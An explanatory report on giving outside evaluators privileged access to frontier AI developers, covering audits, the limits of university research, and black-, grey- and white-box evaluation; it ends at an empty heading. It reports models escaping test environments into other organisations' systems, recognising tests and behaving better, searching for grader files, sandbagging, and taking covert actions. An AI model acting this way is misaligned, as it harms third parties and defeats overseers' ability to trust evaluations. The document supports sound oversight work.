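# Privileged access for trusted outside evaluators when universities cannot check frontier AI

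## What is privileged access for outside evaluators, and why is it proposed?

Privileged access means that a company building advanced AI gives selected outsiders access that ordinary users and most researchers never get, for example to unreleased models, internal computer systems, staff and confidential documents. The outsiders then report their conclusions. These companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the frontier as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the companies that qualify change as the technology advances. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices, such as the nonprofit METR or Apollo Research.

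Developers already publish a good deal about the safety of their models, often in long documents that accompany a release. Supporters of privileged access want everyone else to have some way of knowing whether the developers' own accounts are right.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Most outside evaluation so far has tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from particular points in its training. The developer gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint over the internet, and the evaluator sends it questions and tasks and grades the answers. These tests can show, for instance, whether a model can break into a computer network, but they show very little about what the developer itself does with the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main gap in current practice.

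The concern is developers' internal use of their own models in research, development and operations, often before any public release. Developers have these models write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models. The risk depends partly on the model and partly on the company's practices, such as which permissions it gives the model, whether monitoring software covers everything the model does, and whether anybody reads the alerts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better in the test than it does at work.

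Brundage and colleagues (2026) distinguish between evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records and technology, and may include both evaluation and verification.

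Two METR projects show that outside evaluators can study more than a single released model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. In the other project, METR (2026) reviewed a written argument, the section of an Anthropic risk report on models automating research and development. METR published an original and an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

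### The argument for letting a few outsiders in

The policy case has four steps.

1. Someone without a stake in the outcome should check what developers claim about safety.
2. Open science, the usual check on technical claims, cannot reach the evidence.
3. Publishing all the evidence would expose material that is dangerous or commercially secret.
4. A few vetted outsiders should therefore see the evidence and report what they conclude.

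The case for a disinterested evaluator depends on developers' own judgement being systematically unreliable. Brundage and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to think it is. First, developers do not fully understand the systems they build, and close-knit teams tend to suppress their own doubts. Second, commercial pressure can push safety staff to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early so that a product ships on time. Brundage and colleagues also note that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

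The case for privileged access depends on outsiders being unable to tell accurate company statements from flattering ones, even if no particular statement has been shown to be false. It also depends on companies making statements specific enough to check. For example, an evaluator could check a company's claim that software reviews every action of its internal agents, but not a promise to develop AI "responsibly".

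Open science depends on researchers publishing their methods and data so that others can try to reproduce the results. This fails for frontier AI when the decisive evidence lies outside published papers and public products, as much of it does. According to the same 2026 paper, public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a company's test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper predicts that more of the evidence will be hidden in future. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in house, and may say less about their safeguards for fear of helping criminals. Systems made of several interacting models will reveal less through their final output, and more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose. Privileged access addresses the secrecy, but universities also lack the computing power and money to study such systems,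 and access alone provides neither.

Developers themselves argue against publishing everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is stronger, because nearly everyone benefits when instructions for defeating a safeguard stay private. Secrecy about a training budget chiefly benefits the company, and the public might reasonably want to know the figure. The argument against publishing therefore covers only evidence that a company cannot separate from dangerous or proprietary material, and even advocates of auditing think developers could and should publish more than they do now. The argument also applies mainly to models whose weights (their learned numbers) remain private. If a developer publishes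 the weights, anyone with enough computing power can study the model, but not the company itself.

In ordinary science a sceptic can, at least in principle, repeat the work, but under privileged access a sceptic has only the evaluator's report of what it found. For that report to be credible, the evaluator must be competent and must see what matters, which may differ from what the developer would choose to show. It must also be free to publish unwelcome findings, able to keep secrets, and under no pressure to please the developer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, sets out rules for some of these conditions. Under these rules, developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial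 control and disclose what kind of access it had.

An evaluator could meet all of these conditions without changing what the developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that an evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

The argument also doesn't show that the evaluators must be private, since a government inspector with legal powers would satisfy the first three steps just as well. Advocates of auditing prefer private evaluators on practical grounds, because they doubt that governments alone have the technical expertise, capacity and speed. They may be right, but *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

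### How it differs from other kinds of access

An evaluator with privileged access has the job of reaching a judgement about a particular developer and its claims. That job is narrower than the work done under a research access programme, in which the developer gives approved academics free or cheaper use of its models, and sometimes a few extra features, for projects the academics choose. Nobody expects those academics to vouch for the company, and they do not normally see its internal systems. Ordinary customers get somewhat less access than the academics. Anyone can pay to use most commercial models, but customers see only the finished product with its safeguards switched on, and the terms they agree to may forbid the probing that a safety test requires.

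Inspection under legal powers can resemble privileged access, with outsiders reading records in the company's offices, but the company cannot refuse it. Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, the bank must provide lockable offices and let the inspectors read the relevant systems. Privileged access to frontier AI has mostly depended on the developer's consent. The developer usually picks the evaluator and agrees the scope and timing, under a contract whose terms the public seldom sees.

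### How the idea developed, 2020 to 2023

The proposal in roughly its present form goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Miles Brundage and several of his co-authors then worked at OpenAI. AI companies had by that time issued dozens of statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no means of holding them to any. The paper drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers' trust in an aircraft depends on the laws, norms and institutions behind airline safety far more than on the manufacturer's publicity.

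Their remedy was for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that evidence could disprove. Where the evidence was confidential, auditors could receive "privileged and secured access" to it and judge whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. The authors accepted that developers had good reasons for some secrecy, but warned that developers might be tempted to evade scrutiny for the same reasons.

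They left open who the auditors should be. The options they described were an independent body with government backing and the power to impose sanctions, audits carried out among government agencies, audits by private expert organisations, and internal audits with some of the results published. They acknowledged that no established techniques for auditing AI existed and that somebody would have to pay for the audits. They formally recommended only a task force to research the options, and they insisted that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it. Privileged access and a stronger academia began as parts of the same set of proposals, which also asked governments to fund much more computing power for academic researchers so that universities could test industry's claims themselves.

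A shorter follow-up, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), described what an auditor might tell the public after seeing restricted information. The auditor could either testify that a claim is true or release the information in anonymised or aggregated form. For some claims, the auditor might not need to see the sensitive data at all, because secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique, lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their data to each other.

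Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) dealt with how to release AI systems whose capabilities might be dangerous. Instead of distributing copies, a developer would let people use the system under set conditions and would stop them from modifying it to get around those conditions. This matters for evaluators because a developer can give the public limited access to a model, and an approved person much more, without handing the model over. However, the developer decides who gets access, which is awkward when the person requesting it has the job of judging the developer.

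Large language models had reached the general public by 2023, when Anderljung, Smith and colleagues argued in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that developers alone should not make the decisions about training and deploying them. They used "external scrutiny" to cover auditing, access for outside researchers and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and set out six requirements for it, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. A developer can grant access simply by deciding to, but it cannot make evaluators independent that way, and it may well weaken their independence if it also supplies their resources.

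### The incidents of summer 2026

For several years, developers acted on these proposals in small and irregular ways. In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the developer with access close to that of its own staff. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under internal testing had escaped a closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models (Fortune, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a search of 141,006 past test runs, in which the company found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. The earliest cases occurred in April. A similar case at Meta became public in August.

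Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, wrote that the public knew of these events only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. That is a little too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team had itself noticed suspicious activity. It fits the Anthropic case well, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had detected nothing. The outside partner whose test environment Anthropic was using also missed the problem, and its involvement did not amount to an independent check on Anthropic's controls.

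OpenAI's later technical report strengthened the case for a company-level check. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Apollo Research argued that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development, before outside evaluators usually see a model. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly committed their companies to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

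## What can universities not check about frontier AI, and why?

The case for giving a few selected outsiders special access depends largely on whether university researchers can check developers' safety claims themselves. Thorsten Holz, the scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, thinks they cannot. In an August 2026 *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, he gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but added that people outside those companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

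That overstates the point about discovery, because Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in and had stopped it five days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to Tech Policy Press. But a university that only wants to study such events has no similar chance to discover them. Holz's other points are stronger. A researcher would need the unreleased models and the test environments they escaped from to reproduce the incidents, and the companies' internal records to check their accounts.

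Outsiders can sometimes check a model's work even when the model itself is secret. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with machine-checkable proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes. A proof contains all the evidence a checker needs, whereas the evidence for a safety claim is usually spread across a company's models, test results and working practices. Universities face several obstacles to getting that evidence. More money would remove some of them, but others would remain because only the developer, or a law that overrode it, could give permission.

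### Computing power

Universities have almost stopped producing leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87, universities built one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list may leave some out, but a different selection is very unlikely to reverse the imbalance. The shift began long before the current models. *There is a Model for That* (Koth, 2025) cites earlier studies, including Ahmed et al. (2023), on how computing power, data and expertise moved from public research institutions to companies.

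Frontier AI companies now have far more computing power than universities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip (plausible range about 1.25 to 2.2 million). The estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were 1.6 million and 1.2 million. These totals include the computing used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025.

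The largest academic supercomputer in the United States, Horizon, has 4,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The Texas Advanced Computing Center expected it to enter service in spring 2026 (*NSF LCCF Horizon Supercomputer To Power Breakthroughs for the Nation's Leading Scientists*, 2025). Horizon's chips are newer than the H100, but even if each one does the work of five H100s, OpenAI's fleet had almost 90 times Horizon's computing power. Horizon will also serve 10,000 to 15,000 people a year, many of them in fields such as climate science and medicine.

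A few universities have large computing clusters. Harvard's Kempner Institute reports having 1,144 GPUs after a recent expansion, and UT Austin (2025) is setting aside more than 1,000 for its Center for Generative AI. Most academics have nothing comparable. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) found that even the most powerful university-owned supercomputers tend to peak at a thirtieth of Horizon's speed or less. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

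The gap has also been widening. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year between 2019 and March 2025, while those of governments and universities became 1.9 times as powerful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Allen and Taufer report that an American computing department at the 90th percentile spends $45.5 million a year on research, which is about what Anthropic would spend in ten hours at its third-quarter rate. Meanwhile, the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

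However, checking a model takes far less computing power than building one. A researcher can pay a fee to test a commercial model over the internet, and the company's machines do the computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 6,500 papers on foundation models (large, general-purpose models) from 2022 to 2024. Senior authors at universities led 4,851 of them, and senior authors at companies led 1,425. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs.

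The papers with the most hardware don't dominate citations either. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from the main language-technology conferences. Among those that gave enough detail about their hardware, the best-equipped fifth accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

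This is encouraging, but citations reflect what other researchers found useful, so they are a poor guide to whether anybody is checking the companies. Academics with four GPUs also tend to choose questions they can answer with that hardware. In the sample that Hao and colleagues studied, the papers that used significantly more GPUs were those on pre-training, the initial training of a model on a huge body of data. Only 13% of papers dealt with pre-training. Outsiders can therefore say a good deal about how finished models behave, but much less about how training produced that behaviour.

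Even a university that could afford to repeat a company's final training run would lack most of the work behind it. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to the final training of models it released, and the rest to experiments, artificial training data and other research. An outsider who knew the results of those experiments could skip many of them, so secrecy causes part of the shortage of computing power.

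### Loss of staff to industry

Companies hire many of the people who could do the checking, but industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The number taking jobs in industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145.

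These figures cover only new graduates, so they miss professors who leave for companies mid-career. They also don't show how many of the new academics work on safety. Better pay would presumably keep more people in universities, but those who want to study the newest models would still have a reason to leave, because the models are inside the companies.

### Unreleased models and checkpoints

Holz's own research shows how much outside researchers depend on AI companies' permission. In spring 2026, a team that included the Max Planck institute wanted to measure how well the newest models could exploit software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was not available to the public, so the team ran its tests in collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities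 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited only 15.

Without Anthropic's cooperation, even with a bigger research budget, the team would have had to judge the company's models by Opus 4.6 and would have missed a tenfold rise in a dangerous ability.

Companies have seldom gone further than this kind of collaboration. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared what seven developers offered safety researchers who wanted deep access to models. Anthropic had given employee-level access to one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research, not a university. OpenAI sold a service for training its models further. Google and xAI had published weights, but not for their best models.

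Permission can also come with tight limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers. They soon hit the connection's usage cap, so they cannot run large or thorough tests before the model is released.

A university that can study only the released model, and not earlier checkpoints, also cannot trace when a behaviour first appeared, or tell whether the developer removed it or only taught the model to hide it. Apollo Research argued, for example, that the cause of OpenAI's summer incident arose well before the final checkpoint.

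### Unpublished facts about training and internal use

Developers used to publish more about how they made their models. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had fully open code. The developers of several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose how many parameters (weights) the systems have, how much data they were trained on or how long training took. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on their openness, fell from 58 to 40, according to a summary by Fudan University.

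Outsiders can work around some of these omissions. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates the computing power behind a model from hardware specifications, patterns of use or test scores. But outsiders have no comparable way to learn which permissions a company gives its internal agents or how many alerts its staff ignore.

Missing facts about training can also make a public test result impossible to interpret. Companies publish scores from tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. A university could not find out by repeating the tests, because it would need to know how the model was trained.

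### Terms of service

Models that anyone can use come with legal conditions, and some researchers worry that a safety test could breach them. Sumability's *AI Researchers Call for Safe Harbor to Allow Independent Safety Testing* reports that more than 100 prominent AI researchers signed an open letter about this in 2024. They feared that companies would ban their accounts or sue them for testing without approval, and they asked for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith. Among other reasons, they cited OpenAI's description of The New York Times' searches of ChatGPT as "hacking".

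The letter is good evidence that researchers were afraid, but it doesn't show how often companies punished anyone. That would be hard to establish, since a researcher who quietly drops a project leaves no record of it. A university could pay for lawyers, which might make its staff less afraid, but it cannot change the company's terms.

### Speed of release and speed of publication

Academic research is slow compared with the AI industry. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, authors said their foundation-model projects took a median of 123 days and an average of about 160. Stanford HAI's list of notable models includes 19 that OpenAI released in 2025, or one every 19 days. At that rate, OpenAI would release six more during a typical academic project. The comparison is rough because not all of these models replaced the company's previous best. Still, a model is often out of date by the time a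 journal or conference has reviewed a paper about it. Authors can avoid part of the delay by posting their papers online before review.

Tests also become outdated. Sha Sajadieh, lead author of the AI Index, said at the Brookings Institution event *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026) that models sometimes outgrow a test within months of its creation, even one designed to be very hard.

More money would let universities finish evaluations sooner by paying for larger teams and more GPUs. Permission to test models before release would help more, because an academic who received a model two months early could publish results when customers first get it, which is when the results are most useful. Some delay is worth keeping, though, since other scientists need time to find mistakes in a paper.

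### What academics can still check from outside

Academics can do a great deal of useful work without anyone's permission. They can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and then retrain them or study their internal workings. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the models researchers used most. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities.

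Academics can use a model that was close to the frontier half a year ago to study weaknesses that large language models share. But they cannot assume that a particular closed model has a given weakness, because its developer may have trained it differently and added other safeguards.

Even when a model's weights are published, researchers cannot see how it was trained unless they build it themselves. More than 1,000 researchers from over 250 institutions did so with BLOOM, a language model they released in 2022 along with details of its training methods and data. Koth writes that BLOOM was as powerful as OpenAI's GPT-3 on standard tests, which was a considerable achievement for a public project, although GPT-3 was by then two years old.

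Academics can also study closed models through their public interfaces, by asking many questions and analysing the answers. This works well for studying how a product behaves in ordinary use, such as whether it gives biased advice, or whether a certain trick gets past its safeguards. Researchers who do this test the same product the public uses, whereas a test that the company arranges before release may involve a different version.

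University researchers also produce methods that others can apply to models the researchers cannot access. Holz's team turned its tests into ExploitGym, a benchmark for comparing hacking ability across generations of models. An evaluator inside a company could run such a benchmark on a model that academics will never see. But universities give this work little priority. Only 1.5% of the papers in the study by Hao and colleagues were about toolkits or infrastructure for other researchers.

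### What open scrutiny adds

A university study of a frontier model may draw on less information than a confidential evaluation and still deserve more trust on the points it covers. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that academic authority rests more on shared practices, such as peer review and openness about methods, than on personal expertise. They believe universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of what others produce. But universities need evidence to do this, and the companies hold much of it.

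The clearest advantage of open research is that others can replicate it, and even unusually open evaluators make this only partly possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on its methods, but Cotra acknowledges that METR did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can judge what the findings mean about as well as METR's own staff can, but even if that is true, the reader could not rerun the analysis.

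Published evidence also exposes the evaluators to criticism. Cotra argues that if evaluators reported only an overall verdict on a company, nobody could easily tell whether they had done the job well, and the company could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Outside scientists also have different incentives from company staff, because a disaster would harm them just as much but they gain much less from faster development. Cotra writes that they currently struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because they know so much less than the companies do.

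Professors are also freer than evaluators to choose their questions. An evaluator usually agrees with the developer in advance on what to examine and may never get to a problem that neither of them thought of, while a professor can pursue a hunch that the developer considers irrelevant or would prefer to leave alone. This freedom matters a good deal in a young field. Cotra describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent" and company claims about it as mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so for now the greater need is for new hypotheses and ways to test them.

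Academics don't always live up to these ideals. Among the foundation-model papers that named a type of funder, 29% had company funding, which may make some authors reluctant to annoy those companies. Allen and Taufer worry that researchers whose promotion depends on grants will study what is fundable instead of what they think is most important. Replication also requires authors to describe what they did, but Hao and colleagues found that only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used.

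## What can an evaluator learn at each level of access?

Most outside testers use an AI model much as a customer does, by sending it questions and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little for a serious audit, and describes levels of access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the evaluator study and alter all of them. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access for everything around the model, such as documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

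Writers draw the boundaries between these levels differently. Casper and colleagues treated fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary fine-tuning under grey-box access. Access to the model's chain of thought (its full written reasoning) is another borderline case. An evaluator who reports having had "grey-box access" should therefore also list what the developer provided.

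### Black-box access

An evaluator with black-box access can find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as write code that exploits a software flaw. One clear success is enough to show that it can. The evaluator can also check whether the safeguards stop ordinary attempts at misuse.

A developer can make these tests much more informative by supplying versions of the model that customers never get. If the public version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, lets the evaluator find out. Switching off the filters that screen inputs and outputs helps in the same way, and reading the chain of thought may show that a model could have done a task but deliberately did not.

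*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what evidence an AI audit needs, argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Auditors cannot predict how a model will behave from its training data, training method or network design, because the same data, method and design can produce many different models, so they have to test the trained model itself. Evaluators can also give the same black-box test to rival models with different designs, and repeat it when a developer changes a model's design.

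The main weakness of black-box access is that there are too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a safeguard) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Evaluators also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they may credit the model with caution that comes from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

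### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an evaluator draws n tests at random from the situations a model will meet in real use, and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

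After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people then use the model ten million times, it could fail up to 30,000 times. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these tests alone can't show that. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure. That might be feasible for short questions, but hardly for tasks that take a model several hours.

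Even this bound depends on the tests being a fair sample of real use. Suppose they leave out a kind of use that makes up 1% of all use, such as very long sessions in a rare programming language. If the model failed every time there, its overall failure rate could be about 1.3%, or 130,000 failures in ten million uses. More tests of the same kind could not bring that figure below 1%.

The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and treats the rest as real. Only 100 of the 1,000 tests then provide any information about real use, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%, or 300,000 failures. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests are run. The evaluator will not usually know how many tests the model recognised. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic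 Behaviour* (2025), a position paper by Eric Olav Chen, Vincent Conitzer and others, argues that evaluators must allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically about them.

### Evaluation awareness

Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing organisation AVERI, describes this ability as a by-product of models getting better at reasoning about their own situation. Researchers use the term "verbalised evaluation awareness" when a model writes in its chain of thought that it is probably being tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have reported this in recent models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that models also search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

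Training can make this more common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which verbalised awareness rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning, when a model learns by trial and reward.

Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that the awareness caused some of the better behaviour. An evaluator who only counted covert actions in the first test, without editing the reasoning, would have found little more than half the rate that o3 showed after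 the passages were removed.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unverbalised awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5% and verbalised awareness at 0.8%. Using a newer technique that translates internal activity into text, it found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had never mentioned it. These methods are new and the exact percentages may be inaccurate, but an evaluator who relies on the chain of thought probably misses most cases.

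Evaluation awareness can make reassuring results doubtful, because a model may behave well when it suspects a test, or may sandbag, which means failing at a dangerous task on purpose. But if a model writes a working exploit, it can write exploits, whatever it believed about the setting. Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that awareness materially affects every black-box result. That rule is sensible for tests of deception and loss of control, but too strong for tests in which the model demonstrates an ability.

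Evaluators can try to keep models from recognizing tests by making the tests more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, also suggests limiting what models learn about evaluations during training and suppressing their awareness of being tested. A black-box evaluator can only make the tests more realistic, and would struggle to tell whether that had worked.

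### Grey-box access

With grey-box access, an evaluator can typically see log-probabilities, which show the model's probability for each possible next word. It may also be able to fine-tune the model on its own data, change how the model selects among likely words, and read the scores safety filters give each request.

Log-probabilities partly solve the problem of rare failures. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a certain answer to a question, a black-box evaluator would have to ask about a million times to see it once. A grey-box evaluator can calculate the chance directly from the log-probabilities. But each calculation covers only one question and one exact wording of the answer, so the evaluator still has to think of the right question and account for the many ways a harmful answer could be worded.

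Fine-tuning helps evaluators find abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. If a small set of examples brings back a dangerous skill, a customer who can fine-tune the model might recover it too. Charnock and colleagues think fine-tuning gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do. That estimate could still be too low, since better examples or more training might bring out more. Filter scores show the evaluator how close a blocked request came to getting through, and so where to test further.

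### White-box access

White-box access lets an evaluator search for failures systematically. The evaluator can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for a prompt that breaks a safeguard. Most real attackers have to work without gradients, so a safeguard that survives this search is probably strong, and one that fails may still hold up against the public unless someone steals the weights.

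The evaluator can also look for signs of what the model is representing internally. One method is to give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and record its activations (the numbers passing through the network). The evaluator then trains a simple detector, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The evaluator can suppress the pattern the probe finds, a technique called steering, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

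Apollo Research concluded in May 2026 that evaluators need white-box access, mainly because of this kind of steering. If a model can recognise a test without saying so, an evaluator needs its activations to detect that recognition, and some way to suppress it, before trusting the result. Apollo Research therefore asked for activations and steering tools, along with raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposed that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. The request is fairly modest because the developer has already built the tools. Without this access, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what its steering experiments found.

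White-box methods can also mislead. A probe for test awareness may instead respond to something that tends to accompany tests, such as tidy formatting, and steering may suppress only part of the model's awareness that it is being tested. Even a perfect reading of the weights would show only what training produced, not how the company uses the model.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs access to the model, information about it, and enough time to use both. Their scale of Access Levels combines all three, and each level includes everything in the one before.

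| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and a switch for the filters | The model's standing instructions and tools, dangerous topics in the training data, broad statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
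| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter scores | Detailed settings for tools, and the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, and the filters themselves | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules on staff access to models | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

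Access to more information matters because a test score alone is often ambiguous. For instance, a company may report that its model scored badly at designing cyberattacks. The full transcripts might show that the model couldn't do the task, or that the testers gave it poor tools and gave up early.

The 20-business-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but developers have often allowed far less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week would fall short of AL1 however much of the model they could see. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to rely on existing tests, because they cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Extra documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

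Evaluators have complained about this for some time. In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and that more effort might well have drawn out better performance. In July 2026, testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank briefing, lists METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre among the evaluators that lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

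When Charnock and colleagues published their scale in January 2026, they considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers, but no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

### Access before the final checkpoint

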